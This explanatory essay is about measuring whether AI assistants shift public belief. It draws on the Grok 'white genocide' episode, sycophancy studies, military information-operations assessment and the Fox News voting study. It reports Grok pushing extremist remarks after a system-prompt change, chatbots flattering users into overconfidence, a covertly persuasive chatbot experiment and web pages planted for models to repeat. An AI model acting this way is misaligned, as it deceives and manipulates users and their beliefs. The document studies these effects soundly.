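# Measuring Whether Widely Used AI Assistants Change What the Public Believes

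## What counts as a shift in public belief

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, that people use for everyday tasks like looking something up or drafting an email. So many people now ask questions of the same few systems that a consistent lean in the answers could in principle change what a whole public believes. One well-documented episode illustrates most of the difficulties in measuring whether this has happened.

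On 14 May 2025 Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked Grok to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a dog show photo, asked "is this true?" and got much the same text, according to Newsday. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee, the Associated Press reported in *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial…* (2025). The employee had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company places ahead of whatever the user types. The remarks stopped within hours, and many were deleted. Two months later, after Grok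 had started calling itself "MechaHitler", xAI removed another instruction from the prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

Grok's posts alone don't show whether any of its users changed their minds about South Africa. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the assistant on X, found that the median Grok reply gets 44 impressions and no likes, so many replies may together reach few people, though the median doesn't reflect the occasional reply that spreads widely. Even a full count of readers would not show what they believed beforehand, or whether they took the remarks as information or as a malfunction. A poll would not have helped much either, because Grok would have been only one of several possible causes of any rise in belief in the claim. That same week, the Trump administration had brought a group of white South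 Africans to the United States as refugees, and Musk was posting about the subject himself.

### Belief, attitude and expressed opinion

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that crime is rising. An attitude is a leaning for or against a person, group or policy. An expressed opinion is what a person says, or ticks on a form, when asked. Researchers observe only expressed opinions and infer beliefs and attitudes from them.

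People can change a factual belief without changing the attitude related to it. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, ran an experiment during the 2016 US presidential campaign on Donald Trump's suggestion that crime was rising. On a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant more crime than before, Trump supporters who read his claim without a correction averaged 4.17. Supporters whose article included FBI figures on the long decline in crime averaged 3.31. One paragraph of text produced this large difference, but it had no measurable effect on how favourably they rated Trump. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) offers the explanation that a person's attitude does not depend on most facts about a topic. In its experiments, people first named the belief that mattered most to their position, and arguments against that belief changed the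 attitude more, and for longer, than arguments against a related belief they had not mentioned. An assistant could therefore misinform millions of people about crime without any candidate losing a vote, and polls on the candidates would not reveal the change in belief.

What people say in surveys can also differ from what they believe. In January 2017, Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration…*, showed American adults photographs of two inauguration crowds and asked half of them which photo had more people in it. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters chose the visibly emptier one, against 2% of Clinton voters. Hardly anyone can have seen it that way, so it is more likely that some respondents used the question to show support, which political scientists call expressive responding. A 2023 replication of the pair's journal article, *Misinformation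 or Expressive Responding?* (2018), found the same pattern, but a smaller effect. Across 44 studies that Matthew Graham reviewed in 2026, techniques that discourage such answers shrank the measured gap between the parties by about a quarter, according to the summary *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*. Most of what surveys measure is therefore probably belief. But AI assistants may have only small effects, and a small shift in survey answers could be a change in what people are willing to say.

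### A difference from what would have happened

A population-level belief shift is the difference between what a population believes and what it would have believed without the cause in question (the counterfactual). The word "shift" suggests change over time, but that is the wrong thing to look for. The invented figures below give the share of adults who support some policy.

| | January | June |
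|---|---|---|
| With the assistant (what pollsters see) | 50% | 50% |
| Without the assistant (what nobody sees) | 50% | 46% |
| Shift due to the assistant | 0 | +4 points |

In this example, bad news about the policy would have lowered support by four points over the spring, but a lean in the assistant's answers offset the drop, so a pollster would report no change. It would be just as easy to make the opposite error and credit the assistant with a rise from 50% to 54% that appeared in both rows. If Y₁ is a person's belief in the world with the assistant and Y₀ is the same person's belief in the world without it, the shift is the average of Y₁ − Y₀ over everybody, including people who never use an assistant but hear things from those who do.

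To apply the definition, researchers also have to choose what counts as "without", a step people often skip. For Grok in May 2025, the natural comparison is Grok with its ordinary prompt. For assistants in general, the comparison might be with people typing the same questions into a search engine, or with people never asking them. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same assistant, and no single one is right for every purpose.

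### Averages, spread and certainty

A population's beliefs can change while their average stays the same. Suppose everyone in a town starts at 5 on a ten-point scale, and an assistant moves half of them to 3 and half to 7. The average is still 5, but the town has polarised. An assistant that gave everyone the same moderate answer could instead bring people's views closer together, again without changing the average.

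Certainty can change too, and here there is a worked theory. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to side with what its user already seems to think. They model a perfectly rational user who has seen some initial evidence d₀ and settles on a working hypothesis h\*. An unbiased source would supply fresh examples from the real world, and the user would gradually approach the truth. A sycophantic one supplies examples that fit h\*, which the user mistakes for independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths then average over all the hypotheses users might bring and all the examples they would get in return. The terms in Bayes' rule cancel, leaving

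E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀),

where d₁ is the chatbot's example. Average belief after the conversation equals average belief before it. Each individual, meanwhile, grows more confident. If everyone starts out giving explanation A a 60% chance and explanation B a 40% chance, enough rounds of this will leave about six people in ten nearly sure of A and four in ten nearly sure of B. The average confidence in A is still 60%, so a survey that reported only averages would miss the change entirely.

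The pair also tested the idea on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 (all three are even) with a chatbot's help. With an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% with a version that showed random even numbers whatever the participant had guessed. The unmodified chatbot also raised confidence about as much as one instructed to flatter. A five-minute number puzzle is very different from politics, but Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The subjects included gun rights and abortion, as Tech Policy Press notes in *What research says about AI sycophancy*.

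### How to read an experiment

Nobody can observe the missing row of the table, but researchers can estimate it by randomly assigning some people to get a particular chatbot and others to go without it. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. Apart from chance variation, any later difference between the groups is due to the chatbot.

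Studies use different scales, so they often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. If the answers also follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 54% of it.

A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have thrown the estimate off. If researchers ran the same study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In the 2-4-6 experiment, the two versions of the chatbot differed by 23.6 percentage points, with an interval from 13.2 to 34.0. The effect is therefore very unlikely to be zero, but its size is uncertain by a factor of more than two. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but they don't show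 that there is none.

The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of assigning people to a condition, including those who never saw the persuasive content. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 1,000 people to use a slanted assistant. If 600 of them raise the slanted topic and their views shift by 5 points, while the other 400 people's views do not change, the intent-to-treat effect is 3 points. Dropping the 400 to isolate the effect on people who saw the slant would lose the benefit of random assignment, because those who raised the topic probably cared more about it to begin with. The gap between assignment and exposure can be large with assistants. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), four in ten people with a covertly persuasive chatbot never saw its message.

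### Where a shift could come from

Grok's remarks about South Africa are a case of deliberate steering, in which someone at the company tells the model what to say. Because this kind of steering starts on a particular date, anyone who kept copies of the model's answers can compare those from before and after the change.

Unintended slant is harder to study. A model learns from text and then from human ratings of its answers, and it can acquire a lean that no one chose. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbot design, reports that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average. That finding concerns output slant, meaning the lean in the answers, and doesn't show whether readers' beliefs change. Unintended slant also has no start date, and if the main assistants all lean the same way, switching between them doesn't give researchers a clean comparison.

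Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other humans did. Their figure concerns personal conduct, but if the same sycophancy extends to politics, it would push left-leaning and right-leaning users in opposite directions. Researchers would then need to look for an effect in the spread of people's beliefs and in how certain people are of them.

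Outsiders can also plant material, because many assistants search the web before answering. A government, campaign or company can publish pages in the hope that models will repeat them. Velez and colleagues mention growing concern about this practice, which marketers call generative engine optimisation, and think that biased sources could have larger effects than the hidden instruction they tested. The firm that runs an assistant might not know about the planted pages, and the same pages could affect several assistants.

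### From a model's answer to a public belief

Whichever of these is at work, a chain of five events has to hold before public belief changes:

1. The model says something.
2. A user meets it.
3. The user accepts it.
4. The user retains it.
5. The user passes it on.

Researchers have already divided parts of this chain into steps. Velez and colleagues follow an older tradition in political science by requiring that a person both receive a message and accept it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, divide the later part more finely. In their scheme, a person takes up a belief because of what the AI said, then reasons or acts on it, and finally holds it across time and settings. The scheme is conceptual and has no data behind it, but it suggests that a user's agreement at the end of a conversation is weak evidence that the user will act on the belief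 or keep it. Larson and Lewis (2026), in *Networks shape political attitude change*, address how attitudes pass between people. They studied an effort to improve attitudes toward refugees in sixteen Ugandan villages, and they describe attitude change as a process that happens within social networks as well as within individuals. A shift could therefore spread to people who don't use assistants.

Many US adults could encounter a slanted AI answer. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and 49% said they use AI chatbots, including 24% who use them daily. ChatGPT was the most widely used, by 44% of adults, and Gemini was second with 24%, while 8% used Grok and 6% used Claude. Some 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information, but only 13% use them to get news. People can also see AI answers without using a chatbot, and 60% said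 they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Chatbot users and non-users also differ in age, which matters for politics. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) write in the full *Americans and AI 2026* report that adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, and that roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use a chatbot. Comparing the opinions of users and non-users would therefore partly compare young people with old people. This problem is called confounding, in which a third factor, here age, affects both chatbot use and belief and so can look like an effect of the chatbots.

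The share of adults whose belief changes shrinks quickly because it is the product of the shares at each step. Suppose that a tenth of the 8% of adults who use Grok met the South Africa claim, that a fifth of those accepted it when they otherwise would not have, and that half of those still believed it a month later. That comes to 8 adults in 10,000, not counting anyone they passed the claim on to. The same assumptions give 44 in 10,000 for ChatGPT. The tenth, the fifth and the half are invented for illustration, and nobody has published better figures for the real episode.

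### Assistants and information operations

Governments and political groups have long tried to move public belief, and people who study those attempts have already met most of these problems. An information operation is an organised effort, open or covert, to influence what an audience believes or does. A familiar example is a foreign state running a network of fake social media accounts. A slanted assistant is fairly similar. In both cases, a few people can alter what a very large audience reads, the audience may not realise it, and an observer can measure the output far more easily than its effect.

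Assistants differ from propaganda in ways that mostly make measurement harder. Propaganda usually has to appear somewhere public, where researchers can collect it. Conversations with an assistant are private. Grok's replies on X were an exception, and people noticed them quickly partly because they were public. Users also start the conversation and pick the subject, so their exposure depends on their own interests, and politics is a minor one. By Anthropic's count, about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. But the audience is a large share of the adult population, and many of them come back every day, so even a slight lean has many chances to reach someone.

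The last difference is that companies mostly do not build assistants to persuade people. A researcher who knows a campaign's message can ask people whether they believe it. An unintended slant in an assistant's answers may appear on rent control, vaccines or the causes of a war, so the researcher has to guess beforehand which topics to ask about.

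## Activity and effect in information operations

Armed forces that run information operations have separate names for output and effect. In US military doctrine, a measure of performance, such as the number of leaflets dropped or broadcasts aired, shows whether staff carried out their plan. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the audience changed. Rate (2011), in *Can't Count It, Can't Change It*, complained that people running influence campaigns often confuse the two. His example is a campaign that spreads its message through a website and reports the number of hits as a success. Hits record visits to the site, but they don't show whether the visitors belonged to the intended audience or whether any of them thought differently afterwards.

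### A campaign on paper

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, has written several handbooks for the Pentagon on how to tell whether such campaigns work. In one of them, Paul (2017), in *Assessing and Evaluating Department of Defense Efforts to Inform, Influence, and Persuade*, follows an invented campaign in the invented country of Takanwei. A multinational force is trying to deprive an armed group of its safe havens, and one of its tasks is to persuade villagers to report fighters to a telephone tip line. Paul breaks the plan into a chain, which he calls a logic model, that runs from resources and activities to outputs and then to outcomes. The part about the tip line looks roughly like this:

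| Step | What happens | What staff could measure | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Broadcasts and leaflets advertise the tip line | Broadcasts aired, leaflets handed out | Performance |
| Output | Villagers receive the message | Survey answers on who heard it | Performance |
| First outcome | Villagers phone in accurate tips | Calls, and tips that intelligence staff confirm | Effectiveness |
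| Final outcome | The group loses bases and supplies | Locations of camps, signs of shortage among fighters | Effectiveness |

The first row is easy to fill in because the people who air the broadcasts can count them. The second requires asking the villagers, and Paul suggests adding a question or two to a survey already under way. He also warns against treating exposure as effectiveness, since people can hear a message and ignore it.

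The plan's weakest assumption is that villagers who hear the message will call the tip line. They might detest the group but not call because they fear reprisals or suspect that it has infiltrated the line. Calls could also stop because the fighters have left. So the tip line measures behaviour well but belief poorly, and a lack of calls could mean that the campaign has failed, that it has succeeded, or that people are frightened. Paul advises listing such explanations before the campaign starts and, if the calls don't come, asking interpreters and local leaders why.

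### Afghanistan and the Pentagon's record

In a RAND study requested by the Marine Corps, *U.S. Military Information Operations in Afghanistan*, Munoz (2012) reviewed US psychological operations there from 2001 to 2010 and found mixed results. Face-to-face meetings with councils of elders and local journalists worked best. Some messages never worked and others worked only for a while. US forces found no adequate answer to Taliban propaganda about civilian casualties, and Afghans generally did not respond to offers of money for information on terrorist leaders. Munoz concluded that the operations had not succeeded if their mission was to bring most people in contested areas decisively onto the government's side.

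RAND's press release *U.S. Military's Efforts to Influence Afghan Population Have Grown Less Effective* (2012) says that the operations became less successful as disenchantment with the foreign occupation grew. This is hard to establish because Afghans were losing patience with continued fighting and with President Hamid Karzai's government, and both would have soured opinion regardless of the messaging. The messages could have worked just as well in 2010 as in 2002 and only slowed the decline, or they could have had no effect in either year. Munoz drew on national opinion polls, which measure the combined effect of the war, the government and the messaging. His finding about rewards is firmer because the posters offered a reward for one specific act, and hardly anybody performed it.

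The Taliban's record shows the risk of judging an information campaign by its most successful theme. Their messages about civilian casualties found a wide audience and may have weakened support for foreign troops, yet most polls showed that the great majority of Afghans viewed the Taliban negatively.

Munoz listed the lack of measures of effectiveness among the military's organisational problems. He recommended testing messages on local focus groups and surveying the audience afterwards. Munoz and Dick (2015), in *Information Operations*, found little progress on such measures in the five years after 2010. Paul wrote that the Defense Department was by then spending more than $250 million a year on information operations and related work, and that it was "not clear" whether these efforts were effective.

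The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has criticised how the Department of Defense manages information operations. GAO set out its criticisms in *Information Environment* (2021), testimony based largely on two reports from 2019. It found that the department had adopted a strategy for information operations in 2016 but had no plan to carry it out and had never reviewed the difficulties across its forces. The senior official in charge had passed much of the oversight to someone whose main job was special operations and counterterrorism. The department disagreed with GAO's recommendations, but Congress wrote several related requirements into law. GAO notes that the department issued a new strategy in July 2023 and a plan for implementing it in January 2025.

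GAO criticized leadership and coordination, and did not test whether the operations persuaded anyone. Its criticism helps explain why nobody else had tested this either, because measuring an audience takes money and years of consistent effort, and no senior official had this as a main responsibility.

### Why effects went unmeasured

Some campaigns had aims so vague that no result could count as failure. Paul's fictional staff set out to deny the armed group safe havens and isolate it from "the populace", then find that they cannot assess this objective because they haven't decided which areas and people they mean, how much isolation would be enough, or by when. Paul wants planners to ask "Whom do you want to do what?" and to set a threshold below which they would admit failure. Otherwise almost any later event can pass for progress. The threshold also has to cover the right territory, because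 driving the group from one valley into the next would look like success to anyone watching only the first.

Planners also need a baseline measure of where the audience stood at the start. Paul gives the example of a campaign to get 60% of residents to attend town meetings in a place where 70% already do. Without a baseline, staff could count attendance after the campaign and report that they had beaten their target.

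A baseline alone still can't separate a campaign's effect from the effects of other events in the same period. In the essay *Twelve (Mis)Steps from Sober Assessments*, Masick, a major who assessed such operations for the US military, imagines a public health campaign to encourage handwashing that is halfway through when COVID-19 arrives. Handwashing soars, but little of the rise can be credited to the campaign. The remedy is a comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weekly calls to the Takanwei tip line rise from 40 to 60 in the villages that receive the broadcasts. Over the same weeks, they rise from 40 to 55 in similar villages out of radio range, perhaps because the armed group has just carried out a massacre. The broadcasts then account for about 5 extra calls, but a staff that looked only at the first set of villages would have reported 20. Paul's worked example includes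 baselines and repeated measurement but no such comparison. Masick considers randomised field experiments the best method but suspects that policy would restrict their use in real operations.

Effects can also take so long to appear that the people responsible have already left the job. Paul expects little change in the first weeks of a campaign, while staff are still preparing and distributing material, and faster change later if early adopters visibly benefit. Military units rotate, and *Assessing and Evaluating Department of Defense Efforts to Inform, Influence, and Persuade* (Paul, Yeats and colleagues, 2015), the longer reference work behind the Takanwei example, treats staff turnover as an obstacle to assessment in its own right. One of the first units in the task force that ran US messaging in Afghanistan started to write down standard procedures but left the country before finishing,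 and its successors didn't finish them either, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Contract and Controls Over Information Operations Assessments in Afghanistan Should Be Strengthened* (2013). If a unit cannot keep its own instructions going across rotations, it is unlikely to keep a survey going. Commanders are also used to weapons, whose results are visible at once, and Rate describes how the absence of quick results leads them to doubt information operations as a whole.

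The last difficulty is that the people measuring success often had a stake in finding it. In August 2009 the Army hired a company, Leonie Industries, both to produce messages for Afghanistan and to assess them. The DoD Inspector General found that the contract did not clearly separate the two jobs or set measurable standards for the work. The official who checked the company's monthly invoices compared them with its list of delivered products, so payment, at least, was based on activity. The task force replied that the company was not assessing its own work, but agreed to tighten the rules to avoid that appearance. The Inspector General had found a conflict of interest in the contract's terms, but had not shown that anyone distorted a result.

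The need for funding adds to the pressure. For the 2010 budget, the department asked Congress for nearly $1 billion for information operations. The House Appropriations Committee questioned whether much of the material worked and whether the department could evaluate it. Pressed for details, the department cut its request to $626 million, and the appropriators then took off another $100 million, by Rate's account. In response, Rate called for better measurement, so that practitioners could persuade sceptics that influence operations "are changing the attitudes and behaviors of target audiences". His argument assumes that the operations work, but a useful measurement might also have shown that the sceptics were right.

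Procedures have improved since then. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Africa Command Military Information Support Operations* (2025) examined three sets of activities from the 2024 financial year and found that the command had measured both performance and effectiveness, as the rules require. The public version, released in February 2026 with large parts blacked out, shows that the command followed the procedure but gives no figure for how much the activities influenced any audience. The Pentagon also directs future funds towards activities it considers effective. This is sensible as long as the assessments are honest, but it gives a command that assesses its own work a reason to report good news. Masick admits to having "prioritized looking better over getting better" and to having acted as both operator and evaluator.

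### Counting views in 2016

Social media seemed to make information operations easier to measure, because platforms automatically record who receives what. After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook and Twitter released figures on Russian activity during the campaign, much of it by the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts. People have quoted these figures ever since as if they all measured the same thing.

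Facebook told Congress in October 2017 that about 126 million people may have received content from the agency's pages over roughly two years. Twitter told Congress that automated tweets about the election from Russia-linked accounts drew about 288 million views in the eleven weeks around the vote. In January 2018, Twitter said that about 1.4 million people in the United States had interacted with or followed the agency's accounts.

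Facebook's figure of 126 million is the number of people who had a post appear in their feed, with each person counted once regardless of how many times this happened. Twitter's 288 million is the number of times tweets were displayed. It could represent 288 million people who each saw one tweet or 2.88 million people who each saw a hundred, and some of the "viewers" may have been other automated accounts. The 1.4 million is the number of people who did something, such as liking, replying, retweeting or following. The figures also cover different periods and different sets of accounts, since Twitter's view count included a much wider group than the agency's own accounts. They therefore can't be used to determine which platform mattered more, and dividing 1.4 million by 288 million would not give a meaningful "engagement rate".

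Facebook's figure of 126 million people also depends on counting anyone who had one of the agency's posts placed in their feed, even if they scrolled past without reading it. The same activity sounds much smaller as a share of Americans' feeds, where the company estimated that the agency's posts made up about 1 in 23,000 items.

As with Grok's replies on X, a count of recipients doesn't show whether their beliefs changed. Many followers of a fake partisan page presumably agreed with it already. A later survey study matched Twitter users' exposure with their opinions, but the companies' totals contain no information about opinions.

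### The Breakout Scale

In *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020), Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, proposed rating an operation by how far it has spread from where it began, rather than by its number of views. He chose this measure so that analysts could compare operations quickly, while they were still going on, using evidence that others could check.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
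|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Out of social media and into the mainstream press |
| 5 | Repetition by celebrities, politicians or other prominent people |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

A cluster of fake accounts that mostly talk to one another on X is in category one. If the operators copy the same posts to Facebook and YouTube, the operation reaches category two, even if the accounts still attract only one another. Category three requires claims to spread between real groups on more than one site, for instance when a claim from a fake account turns up among both football fans and anti-vaccine activists. In category four, journalists pick the material up. The 2019 leak of British trade documents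 fits category five. Reddit linked the leak to a Russian campaign, and Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, held up the documents at a press conference. In a category six case, the Internet Research Agency used two Facebook pages in May 2016 to call opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and people turned up to both.

The scale measures spread, which is only loosely related to belief. An operation that convinced a million members of a single community on one platform would stay in category one, while an operation that fooled nobody could reach category four if newspapers ran stories exposing it. The steps between categories also aren't equal, so an average category for a year's operations would mean little. Category six comes closest to measuring an effect because it includes people's actions, but an analyst still has to ask whether the rally or the policy would have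 happened anyway, and a call for violence qualifies whether or not anybody heeds it.

Nimmo joined OpenAI in 2024, and the company has used his scale in its threat reports, which describe the operations it has caught using its models. The first report, in May 2024, covered five operations and placed none above category two. The 2025 and 2026 reports also use the scale to summarize each operation's impact. These ratings are a useful corrective to alarm, because a network can use a chatbot to write thousands of comments in ten languages and still find no audience. But the scale applies to content posted in public. It was never meant for a slant that reaches users inside their own chatbot conversations, where it does not need to spread across platforms or communities.

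### Whether proxies are worth having

Views and breakout categories are proxy metrics, which are easy to count and stand in for a change in belief. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin argued in June 2026 that only behaviour compared with a counterfactual counts as an effect. By that standard, neither 126 million recipients nor a category four rating is evidence of influence. A rise in tip-line calls is evidence only if somebody knows how many calls there would have been without the broadcasts.

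It is right to require a counterfactual, and Masick defines an effect in the same way. Requiring a change in behaviour is more doubtful, because beliefs can change without any visible act. Trump supporters who accepted the FBI's crime figures, for example, liked him no less. Behaviour does have the advantage that an observer can see it, and phoning in a tip takes more than ticking a box to please a pollster or support a party. Paul also wants objectives to specify observable behaviour. But anyone asking what the public believes has to measure belief, even though it is difficult.

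Even with a comparison group, studies of this kind are slow and expensive, and sometimes impossible. Paul points out that a pollster can hardly ask villagers whether they support an insurgency if supporting it is a crime. An analyst might then have to rely on the number of friendly posts online, or on how freely the insurgents move between villages. Paul recommends using several such indicators together because he finds agreement among them more convincing than any one alone. This works only if the indicators can be wrong for different reasons. Views, likes and shares on one platform all rise when the platform promotes a post, so their agreement adds little evidence.

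How precise a measurement needs to be depends on the decision it informs. Paul borrows a rule from the consultant Douglas Hubbard that information is more valuable when people are less certain of the answer and when being wrong would do more harm. A platform deciding whether to remove a network of fake accounts needs only a rough estimate of how far the posts have spread, not a count of how many minds they have changed. A proxy can provide that estimate the same day.

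Proxies can also rule out effects. An operation can directly change the minds only of people it reaches, and some of them drop out at each step between exposure and belief. If 2,000 people in a country of 10 million saw the posts, the operation directly changed the minds of at most 0.02% of the population, even if it convinced them all. It could exceed this limit only if those people persuaded others, which an analyst can partly check by looking for the claim elsewhere.

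The same arithmetic gives strong evidence against a large effect when reach is low, but it is useless when reach is high. Facebook's 126 million people were nearly two-fifths of the US population in 2016, so the ceiling on the direct shift is nearly 40 percentage points. No serious person thought the effect was anywhere near that large, and the figure is equally compatible with no effect.

Analysts also have to be sure that they are measuring reach. In August 2022 the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of covert pro-Western accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. They took the accounts' small followings and low engagement as a sign that such tactics achieve little. Masick objected that few likes and followers don't show a lack of influence. She cites an earlier evaluation of a State Department team that argued with critics of the United States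 on Arabic-language websites. The evaluation acknowledged that silent readers might have been persuaded without leaving a trace, particularly if they thought their own view was unpopular. Her objection means that likes and shares can't set an upper limit on the covert accounts' influence, though it doesn't show that the accounts were effective. To set that limit, an analyst needs the number of people who saw the posts, which usually only the platform has.

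## What studies of propaganda have been able to show

To learn whether propaganda changes minds, researchers have to compare people who were exposed to it with similar people who were not. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok et al., 2021) summarises a review of such studies, which researchers at Princeton University carried out with sponsorship from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The reviewers accepted a study only if it looked at a specific population that an operation had targeted, compared the beliefs or behaviour of exposed and unexposed people, and met minimum standards of statistical credibility. Facebook's count of 126 million recipients would not have met the second criterion, because it covers only people who were exposed. Eighty-two studies published between 1995 and 2020 met all three.

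Bateman and colleagues conclude that some influence operations measurably change what people believe and do. About three-quarters of the studies they reviewed dealt with traditional mass media such as newspapers, radio and television, and the strongest findings there concerned audiences exposed for four to thirty years. The other 21 studies dealt with social media, where the strongest findings concerned exposure lasting days. No study measured effects over weeks or months, and the short studies often didn't check whether the effect lasted.

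Election campaigns fall into that gap, as do many attempts to protect elections, such as the rules that platforms introduced in the months before the 2020 US vote. Averaging the short-term and long-term results can't show what happens in between, because a change seen after three days may be gone in three weeks, while one seen after ten years may have taken the whole decade to build up.

Only one of the 82 studies examined a foreign government's use of social media to sway voters, which was probably policymakers' greatest worry. Journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect, so the share of positive results in the review may exaggerate how often operations work.

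### Why broadcasting gave the clearest results

People choose what they watch, so an outlet's audience differs from everybody else even before the outlet influences it. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, cite a 2003 survey in which 33% of Fox News viewers wrongly believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, against 22% of all respondents. The survey can't show whether the channel misled its viewers or whether people who were already inclined to believe in the weapons preferred the channel.

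Broadcasting sometimes makes it possible to avoid this problem. A ridge blocks a television signal regardless of the politics of the village behind it, and a cable company may add a channel in one town years before the company next door does. In these natural experiments, circumstances rather than a researcher determine who can be exposed. Researchers compare everyone in the places that could receive the signal, including people who never watched, with everyone in the places that could not. The result is an intent-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the difference in viewing between the two groups gives an estimate of the complier effect, which is the effect on people who watched because the signal was available.

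### Fox News in 9,256 towns

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a conservative cable channel, in October 1996. By November 2000, cable companies carried it in about 20% of the 9,256 American towns that DellaVigna and Kaplan studied. The companies had limited room for channels, and they reached agreements with Fox at different times. AT&T Broadband, which had taken over one of the first companies to sign, offered Fox in 32.5% of its towns. Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%. Two neighbouring towns with similar voters could therefore differ in whether they had the channel.

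DellaVigna and Kaplan compared how the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000. The raw figures suggest that Fox hurt the Republicans, whose share rose by 5.9 points in towns with the channel and by 7.1 points in towns without it. But the Fox towns were larger and more urban, and their cable systems carried many more channels. The estimate changed as the pair took such differences into account and gave more weight to towns with more voters:

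| What the comparison allows for | Estimated effect of Fox on the Republican share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.25 points |
| Demographics | +0.27 points |
| Demographics and size of the cable system | +0.80 points |
| The same, among towns in one congressional district | +0.42 points |
| The same, among towns in one county | +0.69 points |

The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. DellaVigna and Kaplan rely on the last two, which have 95% intervals of 0.12 to 0.72 and 0.41 to 0.97 points. About a third of the population could get Fox by cable, so they estimate that the channel moved roughly 200,000 votes nationally. If it had the same effect in Florida as elsewhere, it moved about 10,800 votes there. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency.

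An effect of half a point on a town sounds tiny, but most people in the town never watched. To find the effect on viewers, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate a persuasion rate, f, which is the share of the audience not already voting Republican that the channel convinced to do so:

f = (v₁ − v₀) / (e₁ − e₀) × (t₁t₀ / d)

Here v is the Republican share of the vote, e is the share of residents who watch Fox, t is turnout, and d is the share of adults who vote Democratic. The subscript 1 means towns where cable carried Fox, and 0 means towns where it didn't. The last factor is needed because converting a Democrat adds a Republican vote and removes a Democratic one, while bringing out a non-voter only adds a Republican vote.

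In the comparison within districts, the vote difference was 0.0042. Having Fox on cable raised the share of residents who watched any of it in a week by 0.127. The formula uses this difference rather than total viewing because some people without Fox on cable watched it anyway, perhaps by satellite. Turnout was 0.560 in both kinds of town and d was 0.306, so the last factor is about 1.02 and barely changes the result. The persuasion rate is then 1.02 × 0.0042 / 0.127, or 3.4%.

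The answer depends heavily on who counts as a viewer:

| Definition of a viewer | Within districts | Within counties |
|---|---|---|
| Watched at all in the past week | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| Watched for at least one full half-hour | 11.6% | 28.3% |

The number of votes to explain is the same in both rows, but the second row divides it by fewer viewers and so gives a higher rate. That rate is too high if people who only glanced at the channel were also persuaded. The first row is uncertain too, because the pair had no direct measure of casual viewing for most of the towns and estimated it by scaling up the stricter measure using figures for CNN. The range of 3 to 28% therefore reflects different definitions of a viewer as much as different findings. The 28.3% also has a standard error of 10 points, so allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8 to 48%.

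The main objection to the study is that Fox wasn't assigned to towns at random. If cable companies had added it in towns that were already turning Republican, the same pattern would appear. DellaVigna and Kaplan checked for this in several ways. Within a district or county, once they allowed for the size of the cable system, neither a town's demographics nor its 1996 vote predicted whether it had Fox. Towns that got the channel between 2000 and 2003 had moved no further towards the Republicans from 1996 to 2000 than comparable towns had. The towns that had it by 2000 also showed no significant extra shift between 1988 and 1992, before the channel existed. However, that last estimate was +0.26 points with a margin of error of about half a point, so it can't rule out an existing trend as large as the effect attributed to Fox.

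An earlier draft of the same study found no effect, which is another reason for caution. That draft did not weight towns by their number of voters, included 546 towns with doubtful data, and used data from four fewer states. DellaVigna and Kaplan give sensible reasons for each change, but they made the changes after seeing a null result, and readers can't know whether they would have looked as hard for problems in a positive one.

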